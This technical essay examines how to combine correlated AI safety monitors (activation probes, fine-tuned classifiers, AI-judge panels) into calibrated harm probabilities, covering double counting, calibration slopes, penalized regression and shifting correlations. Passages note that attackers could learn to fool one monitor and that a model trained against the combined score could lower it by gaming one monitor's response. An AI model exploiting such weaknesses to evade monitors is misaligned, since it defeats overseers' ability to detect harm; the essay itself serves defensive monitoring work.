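Suppose *k* equally accurate monitors give graded scores that are normally distributed with the same spread for harmful and harmless transcripts, and every pair of monitors has a correlation of *r* within each group. Adding up the logarithms of their likelihood ratios then overstates the evidence by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)r. To correct for this, the evaluator should divide the total by 1.95 for two monitors with a correlation of 0.95, or by 5 for nine judges with a correlation of 0.5.

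Averaging the monitors' log-odds errs in the other direction, because it is correct only if the monitors overlap completely. If two independent monitors each give a risk of 17%, the average is also 17%, but the correct combined risk is 80%. The combined score in Anthropic's system is such an average, so its calibration needs to be checked before it is read as a probability.

Logistic regression avoids both errors if it has enough labelled cases, because it estimates all the weights together. Two copies of the same monitor then share the weight that one would get.

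### The calibration intercept and slope

To measure these errors, an evaluator takes new cases with known outcomes and fits a logistic regression with the stated log-odds as its only signal. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* gives the equation, which in words is

log-odds of a positive outcome = *a* + *b* × stated log-odds

The calibration slope, *b*, is ideally 1. Van Calster and colleagues explain that a slope below 1 means the stated risks are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too moderate. The calibration intercept, *a*, is ideally 0. A negative value suggests that the score overestimates risk on average, and a positive value suggests that it underestimates risk. This interpretation of *a* is reliable only if the evaluator fixes *b* at 1 while estimating it.

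The table shows both kinds of slope error for a single monitor, again with 1% of transcripts harmful. The monitor's scores are normally distributed, and harmful transcripts score three standard deviations higher on average, so the correct weight is 3. In the second column, someone adds an exact copy of the monitor and treats it as independent. In the third, a penalty halves the weight, and the fit adjusts its constant to keep the average stated risk at 1%.

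| Actual risk | Stated risk with the evidence counted twice (slope 0.5) | Stated risk with the weight halved (slope 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 1% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 55% | 7.5% |
| 50% | 99% | 20% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 42% |

The ranking of the transcripts is the same in every column, so a measure of ranking such as the AUC would not reveal either problem. Counting the evidence twice also raises the average stated risk to about 2.3%, which gives a negative calibration intercept. In the last column, the average is right, and the intercept is 0 if the slope is fixed at 1. If the evaluator estimated the intercept and slope together, the intercept would be 2.8, which would wrongly suggest that the average risk is severely underestimated.

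The transcripts keep the same ranking only if the penalty shrinks all the weights by the same factor. Ridge regression shrinks some combinations of weights more than others, so it can reorder some transcripts.

### Few cases and heavy penalties

An unpenalized fit adapts its weights to chance patterns in the data. On new cases, the errors in the weights make the score vary more without making it more informative, so high predictions tend to be too high and low ones too low. Pavlou, Omar and Ambler (2025), in *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models*, discuss an approximation from 1990 for the resulting slope:

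slope ≈ 1 − (number of signals) / (likelihood-ratio statistic)

The statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood over a fit with no signals. The expected slope is 0.9 with two signals and a statistic of 20, and 0.67 with ten signals and a statistic of 30. Overlap between signals doesn't appear in the formula because it mainly causes errors along directions in which the scores hardly vary. The approximation overestimates the slope when signals are strong. Pavlou and colleagues report that sample sizes based on it may need to be 50% larger at an AUC of 0.85 and twice as large at 0.9.

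A classifier can be overconfident even when its error rate is close to the lowest possible. *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) derives the behaviour of logistic regression with very many signals. With ten cases per signal and practically no penalty, the error rate was 17.4%, against 17.3% for the best possible method, but the stated probabilities were too extreme. In a noisier setting with fewer than about 2.4 cases per signal, some weighted sum separated the training data perfectly and the weights grew without limit. Only about half of the new cases with a stated probability of 75% were then positive. Increasing the penalty turned overconfidence into underconfidence.

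A penalty should apply to the weights but not to the constant in the combined score. Zero is a reasonable default for a weight because it means that the signal is irrelevant. But a constant of zero would give a transcript with average scores a 50% chance of being harmful, which is far too high when harm is rare. For example, the rate of 3.7 self-harm violations per 100,000 responses reported for GPT-5.4 corresponds to log-odds of −10.2. Shrinking this value toward zero by 10% would raise the rate to about 10 per 100,000.

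Šinkovec and colleagues note that if the penalty leaves out the constant, the average prediction equals the observed rate in the data used for fitting. Firth's correction, a mild penalty with no strength to tune, includes the constant and so moves the average prediction towards 50%. This adds at most about half a positive case per fitted parameter. With two monitors and a constant, the predictions could add up to as many as 27.5 positives when the data contain 26, or 4.5 when they contain three. A modified version resets the constant afterwards so that the average prediction matches the observed rate.

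### Alarm thresholds and expected costs

The harm from wrong probabilities depends on how the operator sets the threshold. An operator who always reviews the 1,000 highest-scoring transcripts would choose the same ones under every column of the table. But if the alarm is set at a fixed probability, the actual risk at which it goes off changes with the slope. If the operator refits the score with a heavier penalty and keeps the alarm at 20%, fewer transcripts will trigger it even if the traffic stays the same.

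Suppose a review costs one unit and finding a harmful transcript saves five, so a review is worthwhile if the risk is above 20%. With the weight halved, a stated risk of 20% corresponds to an actual risk of 51%, so the operator skips many worthwhile reviews. With the evidence counted twice, a stated risk of 20% corresponds to an actual risk of 4.8%, so the operator does many reviews that aren't worthwhile.

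For 100,000 transcripts, 1,000 of them harmful, correct probabilities would lead to about 1,170 reviews, which would find 666 harmful transcripts for a net gain of about 2,160 units. Halving the weight would reduce the reviews to about 590, the harmful transcripts found to 480 and the gain to 1,810 units. Counting the evidence twice would raise the harmful transcripts found to 833 but require about 2,900 reviews, for a gain of only 1,260 units.

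At these costs, understated risks do less damage than overstated ones. *Shrinkage invalidates the Hosmer–Lemeshow test* (Ebrahim, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of four kinds of miscalibration, in which predictions that were too moderate never made a medical model worse than treating everyone or no one. In the example, halving the weight also does better than reviewing every transcript or none. But it still misses 186 harmful transcripts that correct probabilities would have caught, and this would matter more if each missed case cost more.

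### Evidence from penalized models

The direct evidence on penalties and calibration comes from medical statistics, where small samples and overlapping measurements are also common. In the 72 simulated scenarios of Šinkovec and colleagues, penalties chosen from the data gave calibration slopes with a median fairly close to 1. But the slopes varied widely between datasets, so an analyst with one dataset could easily get predictions that were much too extreme or much too moderate. More cases reduced the variation, but many outlying slopes remained with 500 cases when positives were rare and the signals only moderately strong.

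Penalties fixed in advance gave steadier calibration slopes. These slopes were generally close to 1 when the signals were strong but below 1 when the signals were moderate, and adding irrelevant signals made the predictions more extreme. The methods hardly differed in how well they ranked cases, so the choice among them would have mattered little for a score that only has to rank transcripts.

van de Wiel, Leday and colleagues (2023), in *Think before you shrink*, judge tuned ridge regression more harshly, but they measure something else. In their simulations of logistic regression, each training set had 50 cases, about half of them positive, and five signals with pairwise correlations of 0.5. Ridge regression with a cross-validated penalty predicted the true probabilities accurately, but its slopes were far below 1. Their slope is inverted. It comes from regressing the predicted log-odds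 on the true ones, so a value below 1 means that predictions are too moderate. Under the usual definition it would mean that they are too extreme.

A score can be perfect on one slope and poor on the other, because the two are not simply reciprocals. Suppose the true log-odds have a variance of 1 and the predictions equal 0.7 times the truth plus independent noise with a variance of 0.21. The predictions' variance and their covariance with the truth are then both 0.70. Regressing the truth on the predictions gives a slope of 0.70/0.70 = 1, while regressing the predictions on the truth gives 0.70. Imperfect information makes any well-calibrated score more moderate than the truth, so low inverted slopes do not by themselves show that stated risks fail to match observed frequencies.

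van de Wiel and colleagues prefer their version partly because the usual slope also reflects the spread of the predictions. They refer to work by Stevens and Poppe (2018), in *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration*, who found that 30 of 40 recent papers interpreted the slope explicitly as a measure of calibration. Van Calster and colleagues also warn that a slope near 1 and an intercept near 0 do not guarantee a good calibration curve. A score could overstate medium risks and understate high ones in a way that a straight line averages out.

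The inverted slope still helps detect weights that a penalty has shrunk too far. In samples of 50 people from a large study of blood pressure, van de Wiel and colleagues found that ridge regression shrank the weight of body mass index too much, because this strong predictor shared its penalty with weaker ones. The same could happen to the weight of a good monitor combined with several poor ones. In the logistic simulations, a separate penalty for each signal, a penalty fixed in advance and Firth's correction all gave inverted slopes closer to 1, although the fixed penalty shrank the weights of strong signals too much.

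Pavlou and colleagues measured how often a fit has an acceptable slope, which they define as between 0.85 and 1.15. They simulated an outcome with a 10% base rate and an AUC of 0.7, and chose sample sizes that gave a median slope of 0.9 without a penalty. With six signals, 60% of the unpenalized fits had an acceptable slope. They then multiplied all the weights in each fit by a shrinkage factor estimated from 200 bootstrap samples. This brought the median slope close to 1 but made the slopes vary more, so the acceptable share rose only to 65%.

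The variation was greatest with few signals because the usual sample-size rules let small models use less data. With four signals, only 54% of unpenalized fits were acceptable, compared with about 73% with 12. A safety score that combines two or three monitors could easily have this problem.

Pavlou and colleagues found a similar pattern in records of 16,679 heart-valve patients, 7% of whom died in hospital. They repeatedly drew samples of 2,250 or 2,740 patients, fitted a model with 11 signals and tested it on the remaining patients. Uniform shrinkage and two versions of ridge regression all brought the slope closer to 1 on average but made it vary more between samples. Acceptable slopes still became more common overall. They recommend some form of shrinkage unless the number of signals is very small, but advise against using it to justify a smaller sample.

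### When a test mistakes shrinkage for a wrong model

Ebrahim's reanalysis of glaucoma data shows that a strong penalty on heavily overlapping signals can produce poorly calibrated probabilities even when the ranking is good. The data cover 196 eyes, half of them with glaucoma, and 62 measurements of the optic disc. The highest correlation between two measurements is 0.996, and an unpenalized logistic regression has no finite solution. Ridge regression ranked the eyes well, with an AUC of 0.905, but its calibration slope was 2.43. If the intercept is near zero, correcting for that slope would change a stated probability of 70% to 89%.

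Some of this comes from how Ebrahim chose the penalty and measured the slope. Ebrahim appears to have used the heaviest penalty whose cross-validation error was within one standard error of the lowest. That penalty was about 15 times the one with the lowest error. Ebrahim also measured the slope on the same 196 eyes used to fit the model. An unpenalized fit has a slope of exactly 1 on its own training data whenever it has a finite solution, and any ridge penalty pushes that slope above 1. Ebrahim cautions that 2.43 does not estimate how the model would perform on new patients.

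The paper is mainly about the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which sorts cases by predicted risk, divides them into groups (usually ten) and compares the expected and observed numbers of positives in each group. The test assumes an unpenalized fit, so it can reject a penalized model even when the logistic equation is correct. In simulations where the equation was correct, the test rejected 92% to 100% of models at typical penalties. In one of these simulations, it rejected 99% of correct models at the penalty that gave the most accurate probabilities. The test's p-value for the glaucoma model was below 0.00001 at the chosen penalty, but this isn't proof that the model was badly wrong, as researchers would normally conclude.

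Ebrahim separates whether the equation has the right form from whether the stated probabilities match the outcomes, which the usual reading of the test confuses. A penalty can make the probabilities fail to match the outcomes even when the equation has the right form. After a correction for the expected effect of shrinkage, the p-value for the glaucoma model was about 0.03 with ten groups and 0.17 with 20. In a second set of 170 eyes, the corrected test gave no evidence against the model at any penalty or grouping.

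Ebrahim concludes that the glaucoma model should be recalibrated rather than rebuilt, because its predictions are too moderate but mostly in the right order. This seems right about the main error, although a corrected p-value of 0.03 leaves some doubt about the form of the equation. The original test also correctly detected that the stated probabilities did not fit the outcomes. Van Calster and colleagues still advise against the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, because its p-value does not show the type or size of the miscalibration and the test often misses real problems.

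### Repairing the probabilities

If the evaluator has not fixed the penalty in advance, the first step in repairing calibration is to pick a suitable measure for choosing it. Log loss is a good choice because it depends on the probabilities. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the score gave to the actual outcome in each case. If a transcript turns out to be harmless, a stated risk of 80% gives a log loss of 1.6 and a stated risk of 99% gives 4.6. Classification error counts both as the same mistake. Also, when 1% of transcripts are harmful, a score that classifies every transcript as harmless has an error rate of only 1%, even though it misses every harmful one.

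Clarté and colleagues compared choosing the penalty by log loss with choosing it by classification error in their theoretical setting. Log loss usually led to much less overconfidence, with nearly the same accuracy. The advantage reversed in some settings with more data and more noise, so calibration still needs checking when the penalty is chosen by log loss.

In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) split log loss into calibration error, which the best possible relabelling of the scores would remove, and refinement error, which would remain. They show that in logistic regression with many signals, different penalties minimize the two errors, so the penalty with the lowest total loss may minimize neither. They recommend choosing the penalty by the loss after recalibration. This reduced the final loss by 2% in one theoretical example with half as many signals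 as cases, and by up to 25% in other settings. With two or three monitors, the gain is probably small. The method can also overfit when there are few held-out cases.

The evaluator then recalibrates the score on cases not used to fit the weights. Platt scaling fits the intercept *a* and slope *b* of the calibration equation, then uses them to correct future predictions. In the table's last column, it would estimate *a* = 2.8 and *b* = 2 and correct a stated 20% to roughly 50%. Temperature scaling estimates only *b*. Berta and colleagues note that an intercept is also necessary when the classes are unbalanced. Platt scaling is therefore the safer choice when harm is rare.

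Isotonic regression replaces the stated risks with the non-decreasing sequence that best fits the outcomes. Suppose three equally large groups have stated risks of 5%, 10% and 20%, but 2%, 6% and 4% of their cases are positive. Isotonic regression keeps 2% for the first group and gives the other two their pooled rate of 5%. This flexibility lets it correct calibration errors whose shape Platt scaling can't fit, but with few positives its steps reflect random variation. With a few dozen positives, Platt scaling is usually the better choice because it estimates only two numbers.

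Recalibrated probabilities also have to match the base rate where the operator uses them. If the recalibration set is half harmful and the traffic is 1% harmful, the evaluator subtracts 4.6 from the log-odds, which is the difference between the log-odds of 50% and 1%. A probability of 95% then becomes 16%. The correction is exact if harmful transcripts have the same score distribution in the recalibration set as in the traffic, and harmless transcripts do too. Artificially generated attacks may be easier or harder to detect than real ones, in which case the correction isn't enough.

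Van Calster and colleagues describe a case in which correcting for the base rate would have made the predictions worse. Researchers developed a model for coronary artery disease on 5,677 patients, 31% of whom had the disease, and tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, 44% of whom had it. Correcting for the higher base rate alone would add about 0.56 to the log-odds. But the model already overestimated risk in Innsbruck, with a calibration intercept of −1.04 and a calibration slope of 0.63. Refitting the weights on the new patients improved calibration. If there are too few new cases for a full refit, an evaluator can re-estimate only the constant from a labelled sample of the new traffic.

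Finally, the evaluator should report the slope with an interval, measured on cases used for neither fitting nor recalibration, because Platt scaling always gives a slope of exactly 1 on the recalibration cases. Pavlou and colleagues use a formula for the variance of the slope. It gives a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 1.5 with 26 positives and about 0.8 to 1.2 with 200, assuming an AUC of 0.7, a true slope of 1 and far more negatives than positives. As with correlations, the evaluator should resample related transcripts as a group.

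A score can be poorly calibrated in some settings even when the confidence interval for its average slope is narrow. *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission*, a study of COVID-19 models in several countries, reports an average slope of 0.85 for one model, with a confidence interval from 0.68 to 1.02, but the range expected for a new country was 0.45 to 1.25. An evaluator with data from several products or groups of attackers could similarly report the slope for each.

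### Errors that recalibration leaves in place

Recalibration changes the probability attached to each combined score, but it can't separate transcripts that have the same score. Suppose the correct log-odds are 0.2 times the probe's output plus 0.8 times the judge's, but the combined score weights each at 0.5. One transcript gets 4 from the probe and 0 from the judge, and another gets 0 from the probe and 4 from the judge. Both have a combined score of 2, although their actual risks are 69% and 96%. If these two kinds of transcript are equally common and no others have this score, recalibration gives both a risk of 83%.

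83% of these transcripts are harmful, so that figure is calibrated, but it is wrong for every one of them. If attackers learn to fool the judge and all such transcripts are of the first kind, the score will still be 83% when the actual risk is 69%. Van Calster and colleagues call calibration for every combination of signals "strong" calibration and regard it as utopian. Getting closer to it requires better weights or a different equation.

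Double counting can cause the same problem when only some signals are copies. *Induction of Selective Bayesian Classifiers* (2013) points out that a redundant signal in naive Bayes reduces the influence of the others. Suppose the two monitors from the first example are exact copies, and a third, independent monitor has the same accuracy. A transcript flagged only by the two copies has a 4% chance of being harmful, and so does one flagged only by the third monitor. Naive Bayes gives the first transcript a 46% chance and the second 0.9%. Any recalibration that preserves the ranking can't give the first transcript a lower risk than the second, so the evaluator has to remove the copy or fit the weights jointly.

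The evaluator can check for a wrong split by adding one of the original signals to the recalibration equation. If that signal's weight in the equation is clearly different from zero, the combined score gives the signal too much or too little weight. But with the 100 transcripts that the probe and the judge scored, this check would usually miss even a badly wrong split.

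## Combining probes, classifiers and AI judges

Splitting the weight wrongly between two monitors matters only when they disagree, so how much combining them helps depends on whether they make different mistakes. Researchers have studied this for probes, fine-tuned classifiers and panels of AI judges, but their results are hard to compare because some measured the correlation between the monitors' scores and others the correlation between their errors.

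### Why a probe adds more than a second classifier

In the experiments behind Anthropic's system, Cunningham and colleagues compared three monitors. One was a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, the model they were guarding. The other two were separate language models fine-tuned to flag harmful exchanges, a small one built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and an extra-small one about a third of its size. They combined pairs of monitors by averaging their log-odds. For a fair comparison, they set every monitor and combination to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations.

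The probe and the small classifier together let through the fewest harmful exchanges, and did much better than either alone. Pairing the two classifiers used more compute but helped less, and their scores were more correlated. The probe's lower correlation with the small classifier is a little surprising, because the probe learned from the same kind of data, with labels from another fine-tuned classifier. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the probe uses information the classifiers miss.

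A simple calculation shows why low correlation helps and why the exact weights hardly matter. If two monitors are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of ρ, weights of *w* and 1 − *w* leave the following share of a single monitor's error variance:

w² + (1 − w)² + 2w(1 − w)ρ

If two scores have equal variance and correlation ρ, weighting them equally leaves (1 + ρ)/2 of the variance of either score alone, which is 75% at a correlation of 0.5 and 95% at 0.9. At a correlation of 0.5, the deployed weights of 0.55 and 0.45 leave 75.25%, while weights of 0.9 and 0.1 leave 91%. The variance changes little near equal weights, which helps explain why they did almost as well as the best weights, and why tuning the weight on the test exchanges probably exaggerated this pair's results only slightly.

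### Correlated scores and correlated errors

Cunningham and colleagues measured the correlation between the probe's and the classifier's scores, although they describe the two as making more independent errors. Scores can correlate even if the monitors' mistakes are unrelated. Measuring shared mistakes requires labels showing which transcripts are harmful. For each monitor, the evaluator records a 1 for every transcript the monitor misjudges and a 0 for every other transcript, then correlates the two lists, separately for harmful and harmless transcripts.

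If two monitors miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the harmful transcripts and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For example, if two monitors each miss 10% of the cases they should flag, both would miss the same 1% of cases if their errors were independent, but 3.7% if their errors had a correlation of 0.3. At that correlation, disagreement between the monitors would reveal 63% of either one's misses, down from 90% with independent errors.

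*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula to compare yes-or-no outputs with probes on activations as ways of reading a model's judgement. It tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims and counted how often two models both accepted a false claim. With outputs and probes set to accept claims equally often, this happened for 13.3% of false claims with outputs and 9.1% with one type of probe.

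Nearly all of the improvement came from higher accuracy. The first term of the formula, the overlap expected from independent errors, fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the second term, due to correlation, fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The error correlation was slightly higher for probes (0.28) than for outputs (0.25), so replacing two judges with two probes doesn't make the errors more independent. This does not contradict the Anthropic result, because Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of probes with pairs of outputs, while Anthropic's system pairs a probe with a classifier.

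Choosing models from different developers also helped little. With the same type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Gorbett and colleagues point out that a model with less correlated errors can also be less accurate, which cancels the benefit.

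### How many votes a panel is worth

For a panel of judges, error correlations can be summarised as a number of effective votes. The average of *n* independent errors, each with variance s², has a variance of s²/n. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is s²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. That equals the variance for a smaller number of independent judges, namely

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

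Nine judges with an average error correlation of 0.4 provide the equivalent of 9/(1 + 8 × 0.4) = 9/4.2 ≈ 2.1 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.4 = 2.5. Adding up the evidence from overlapping monitors as if they were independent overstates it by the same factor, which is 4.2 in this example.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* applies this formula to nine language models from seven families. The judges labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In two datasets they decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, and in the third they chose the more plausible of two explanations. Each item also had labels from 100 people, and a judge's label counted as an error if it differed from the majority's. The average correlations between the judges' errors were 0.39, 0.35 and 0.33, which give 2.2, 2.35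 and 2.5 effective votes.

The result was about the same when the judges chose the better of two answers, with 2.0 effective votes. Rewording the prompt hardly changed it. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated and reduced the number of effective votes from 2.2 to 1.9.

The number of effective votes differs from effective dimensionality, which uses the average squared correlation. Nine judges whose errors all correlate at 0.4 have an effective dimensionality of 3.9 but only 2.1 effective votes. The number of effective votes is more relevant for a panel that votes or averages, because it measures how much averaging reduces the errors, while effective dimensionality measures how many directions they vary in.

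A single shared cause could produce most of this correlation. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) represents each model's tendency to err as a common factor plus independent noise:

Z = √ρ × common factor + √(1 − ρ) × own noise

A model errs when its *Z* falls below a threshold. The correlation in this equation is between the unobserved *Z* values, and it is higher than the correlation between the resulting errors. If all nine judges had the panel's average error rate of 32% and the observed error correlation of 0.39, the equation would predict about 280 items that all nine get right and about 50 that all nine get wrong. The actual numbers in the first dataset were 290 and 51. The common factor may be how hard an item is for language models. This differs from how much people disagree about an item, which explained only a small part of how far the panel fell short of independent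 voting in that dataset.

The number of effective votes does not show whether a panel will beat its best member. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatically labelled shopping data, a panel of 21 judges, each a different combination of model and prompt, had an average error correlation of 0.36 and about 2.6 effective votes, yet it outperformed each individual judge. The nine-judge panel performed about as well as its best judge on one dataset and worse on the other two. Whether a panel beats its best judge depends partly on how much better that judge is than the rest.

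### Why reweighting the judges did not help

Unequal weights might recover some of the lost accuracy if some judges are better or less redundant than others. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tests three ways to weight the judges. One estimates their error patterns from their votes alone. Another weights each judge by its accuracy. The third uses the inverse of the error correlation matrix, which gives less weight to judges whose mistakes resemble the others'. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts, and its last row shows the accuracy predicted for independent judges.

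| Method | Sentence pairs, first set | Sentence pairs, second set | Explanations | Choice of better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Error patterns estimated from votes | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Weighted by accuracy | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Inverse error correlations | 72.4 | 78.4 | 86.2 | 94.1 |
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
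| Prediction for independent judges | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

The first two methods closed at most 11% of the gap between majority voting and independent judges. Using inverse correlations closed 21% of the gap on the choice of answers but made the verdicts on explanations worse. The paper suggests that this method overfits the correlations, but ordinary collinearity is probably not the main reason. If every pair of judges had the average correlation for the explanations, 0.33, each judge's VIF would be only about 1.35. Another possible cause is that the method ignores accuracy, so a poor judge that makes unusual mistakes can get a large weight.

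The paper's results don't fully support its conclusion that no weighting can overcome the correlation. Using only the best judge is also a weighting, and it would have closed 46% of the gap on the second set of sentence pairs. Picking that judge requires labels, but so does weighting by accuracy. Accuracy weights also barely differ from equal ones here, because the judges' accuracies were similar (64% to 72% on the first set). The paper does not test weights fitted jointly to the labels, as in logistic regression, which could give most of the weight to one judge where that helps. But even the best judge was 4 to 22 percentage points below the prediction for independent judges, so better weights could recover only part of the loss.

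### A forecasting score whose diagnostics disagree

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) fits its weights jointly and reports unusually complete diagnostics. It tries to predict whether fine-tuning a model on a given dataset will make a particular failure, such as deception or sycophancy, significantly more common. Each row of its data is therefore a combination of a model, a dataset and a type of failure, rather than a transcript. Two of the four signals come from AI judges.

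A logistic regression combines four signals. The first is a score for how coherently the dataset pushes towards a given type of failure. One AI model reads the dataset and reports on it, and another assigns the score. The second signal is the highest of these scores across all types of failure, as a measure of how broadly the dataset encourages misbehaviour. The third is how often the given type of failure emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs, and the fourth is how often the model to be fine-tuned already chooses the misaligned answer.

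Some of the usual checks look reassuring. The 2,336 training rows contain 574 positives, or about 143 per weight, and the condition number is 7.9. But the two judge-based signals have a correlation of 0.97, and each has a VIF of 16. The condition number is still below its cut-offs because, as in the earlier example, they are more lenient than those for the VIF.

The overlap affects the weights. Without a penalty, the highest judge score gets a weight of 2.81 and the score for the specific failure gets −0.79. Taken literally, the negative weight means that, of two datasets that encourage misbehaviour equally broadly, the one that pushes more coherently towards deception is less likely to cause it. Chen and colleagues call the negative sign an artifact of pairing a score with its own maximum. They tested this by removing signals, refitting and making forecasts for new models and new datasets.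 The table gives the AUC and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

| Signals in the fit | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.797 | 0.134 |
| Without the judge's score for the specific failure | 0.802 | 0.133 |
| Without the highest judge score | 0.809 | 0.132 |
| Without either judge score | 0.736 | 0.148 |
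| Without the model's earlier rate of misaligned answers | 0.782 | 0.139 |
| Without the failure's earlier frequency | 0.655 | 0.165 |

Removing only the signal with the negative weight did not make the combined score worse. Neither did removing only the one with the largest weight, although Chen and colleagues write that the fit depends almost entirely on it. The score got worse only when both were removed, which shows that reading the dataset helps. The final version adds a light ridge penalty, which changes the two weights from 2.81 and −0.79 to 2.40 and −0.50. Their sum falls only slightly, from 2.02 to 1.90, while their difference falls from 3.60 to 2.90, as expected for signals that are near-duplicates.

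The fourth signal, the model's earlier rate of misaligned answers, has little collinearity with the others (VIF 1.2), but its weight of −0.19 is uncertain. The p-value is 0.003 if all rows are treated as independent, but many rows share a dataset. When Chen and colleagues allowed for this, the p-value rose to 0.09 and the interval included zero. Removing this signal lowered the AUC by 0.015, so it may still be useful, but with only 426 test rows a difference this small could also be chance.

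They also gave the same four signals to a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and asked it for a probability. It ranked the cases nearly as well as the fitted score did, with an AUC of 0.785. But its Brier score of 0.206 was worse than the 0.173 it would have got by always answering 22%, the share of test cases that were positive. So an AI judge that combines other signals may rank cases well but still need recalibration before anyone uses its probabilities.

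### When the signals disagree

In the example with 100 transcripts and a correlation of 0.95 between the probe and the judge, the sum of the two weights is much less uncertain than either weight alone. When both signals are +1, the predicted severity is the sum of the weights, with a standard error of 0.10. When the probe is +1 and the judge is −1, the prediction is the difference between the weights, with a standard error of 0.63. The table adds two intermediate cases and assumes that both true weights are 0.3 and that the scores are normally distributed.

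| Probe | Judge | True severity relative to the average | Standard error of the prediction | Share of transcripts with a gap at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 100% |
| +1 | +0.5 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 11% |
| +1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.16% |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 0.63 | 1 in 4 billion |

A gap of two standard deviations would almost never occur by chance under these assumptions. If one appears, something has probably changed, such as an attacker learning to fool one monitor. The standard error of 0.63 is then too small, because it assumes that the equation fitted to ordinary transcripts still applies. The overall prediction error would not reveal the problem, because almost all the test transcripts would resemble the first two rows.

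The predicted risk can be very uncertain when positives are rare. With 26 positives and two weak monitors that correlate at 0.95, the standard error of the predicted log-odds is about 0.20 when both monitors read +1 and 1.24 when one reads +1 and the other −1. If the predicted risk in the second case is 20%, the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 74%, even without counting the uncertainty in the constant term.

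Ridge regression makes these predictions steadier by pulling the two weights together, so that opposite readings largely cancel out. With a penalty of 0.1, the standard error of the prediction for readings of +1 and −1 falls from 0.63 to 0.21. If the true weights are both 0.3, the average prediction is correctly 0. But if they are 0.6 and 0, the average prediction is 0.2 when it should be 0.6. The smaller standard error could give an operator false confidence in a prediction that mainly reflects the penalty.

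### When correlations change after fitting

Signals that almost never disagree in the training data can disagree often in later data. In *Collinearity*, Dormann, Elith and colleagues simulated this problem for ecologists, who often fit a model in one region or climate and use it in another. They generated 4,000 datasets, each with 1,000 cases and 21 signals, 20 of which formed four correlated groups of five. They then compared 23 methods on new data in which the correlations were the same, slightly stronger, slightly weaker, weaker only at high values, or absent.

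Small changes in the correlations had little effect on the average prediction error, however strongly the signals had originally overlapped. When the correlations disappeared, or when they weakened only at high values, errors increased substantially and varied much more, especially for signals that had overlapped heavily. Weakening at high values matters particularly for safety monitoring, because attacks could make two monitors disagree about the most dangerous transcripts while they still agree about ordinary traffic. Even then, the average correlation over all traffic might hardly change.

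The probe and judge example follows the same pattern. Least-squares weights add an error of 0.02 to predictions if the correlation in the new data stays at 0.95, 0.03 if it falls to 0.90, 0.11 at 0.50 and 0.21 at zero. With a ridge penalty of 0.1, the added error at zero correlation would be 0.03 if the true weights were 0.3 and 0.3, and 0.11 if they were 0.6 and 0.

Ridge regression was also among the best methods in the simulations of Dormann and colleagues when the correlations vanished, as was the much simpler method of keeping only one of any two signals whose correlation exceeds 0.7. However, in four of the five relationships they simulated, no more than one signal from each correlated group affected the target, which favours dropping the rest. The simpler method is less suited to two monitors that both detect harm. Principal components regression did no better than ordinary regression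 when the signals were very strongly correlated. Dormann and colleagues also found that most methods worked adequately when the condition number was below 10, and that the common cut-off of 30 was too lenient.

Real data provides similar evidence. *Collinearity in ecological niche modeling* reports that models of where species live performed worse in new regions partly because the correlations between environmental variables had shifted. Chen and colleagues needed forecasts that would work for AI models stronger than any in the training data. When the datasets were new but the AI models were familiar and weaker, flexible machine-learning methods reached an AUC of up to 0.95, compared with 0.92 for logistic regression. On the stronger models, logistic regression did better, with an AUC of 0.79 compared with 0.74 to 0.77 for the flexible methods. The two tests differed in many ways, so changed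 correlations may explain only part of this, but choosing a combiner by its results on familiar models would have meant picking the wrong one for the stronger models.

Such shifts are to be expected in AI systems for several reasons. A probe reads the activations of one particular model, so a new version of the model generally needs a new probe, which may overlap with the classifier to a different degree. The mix of traffic also changes. A cascade, in which the first monitor's score determines which exchanges reach the second, changes the correlation too. If two normally distributed scores correlate at 0.95 in all traffic, they correlate at only about 0.75 among the 5.5% of exchanges with the highest scores on the first monitor. If the combined score will be used only on escalated exchanges, it is therefore better to fit the weights on those exchanges.

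Training a model to get a low combined score may cause the largest shift. The score can fall because the model's behaviour becomes safer, which should lower both signals, or because training changes only what one monitor responds to, in which case the signals stop moving together. A negative weight on one monitor makes this worse, because the model could then lower its combined score by *raising* that monitor's harm score. Weights fitted before the training don't protect against this, because they come from data in which the signals moved together.

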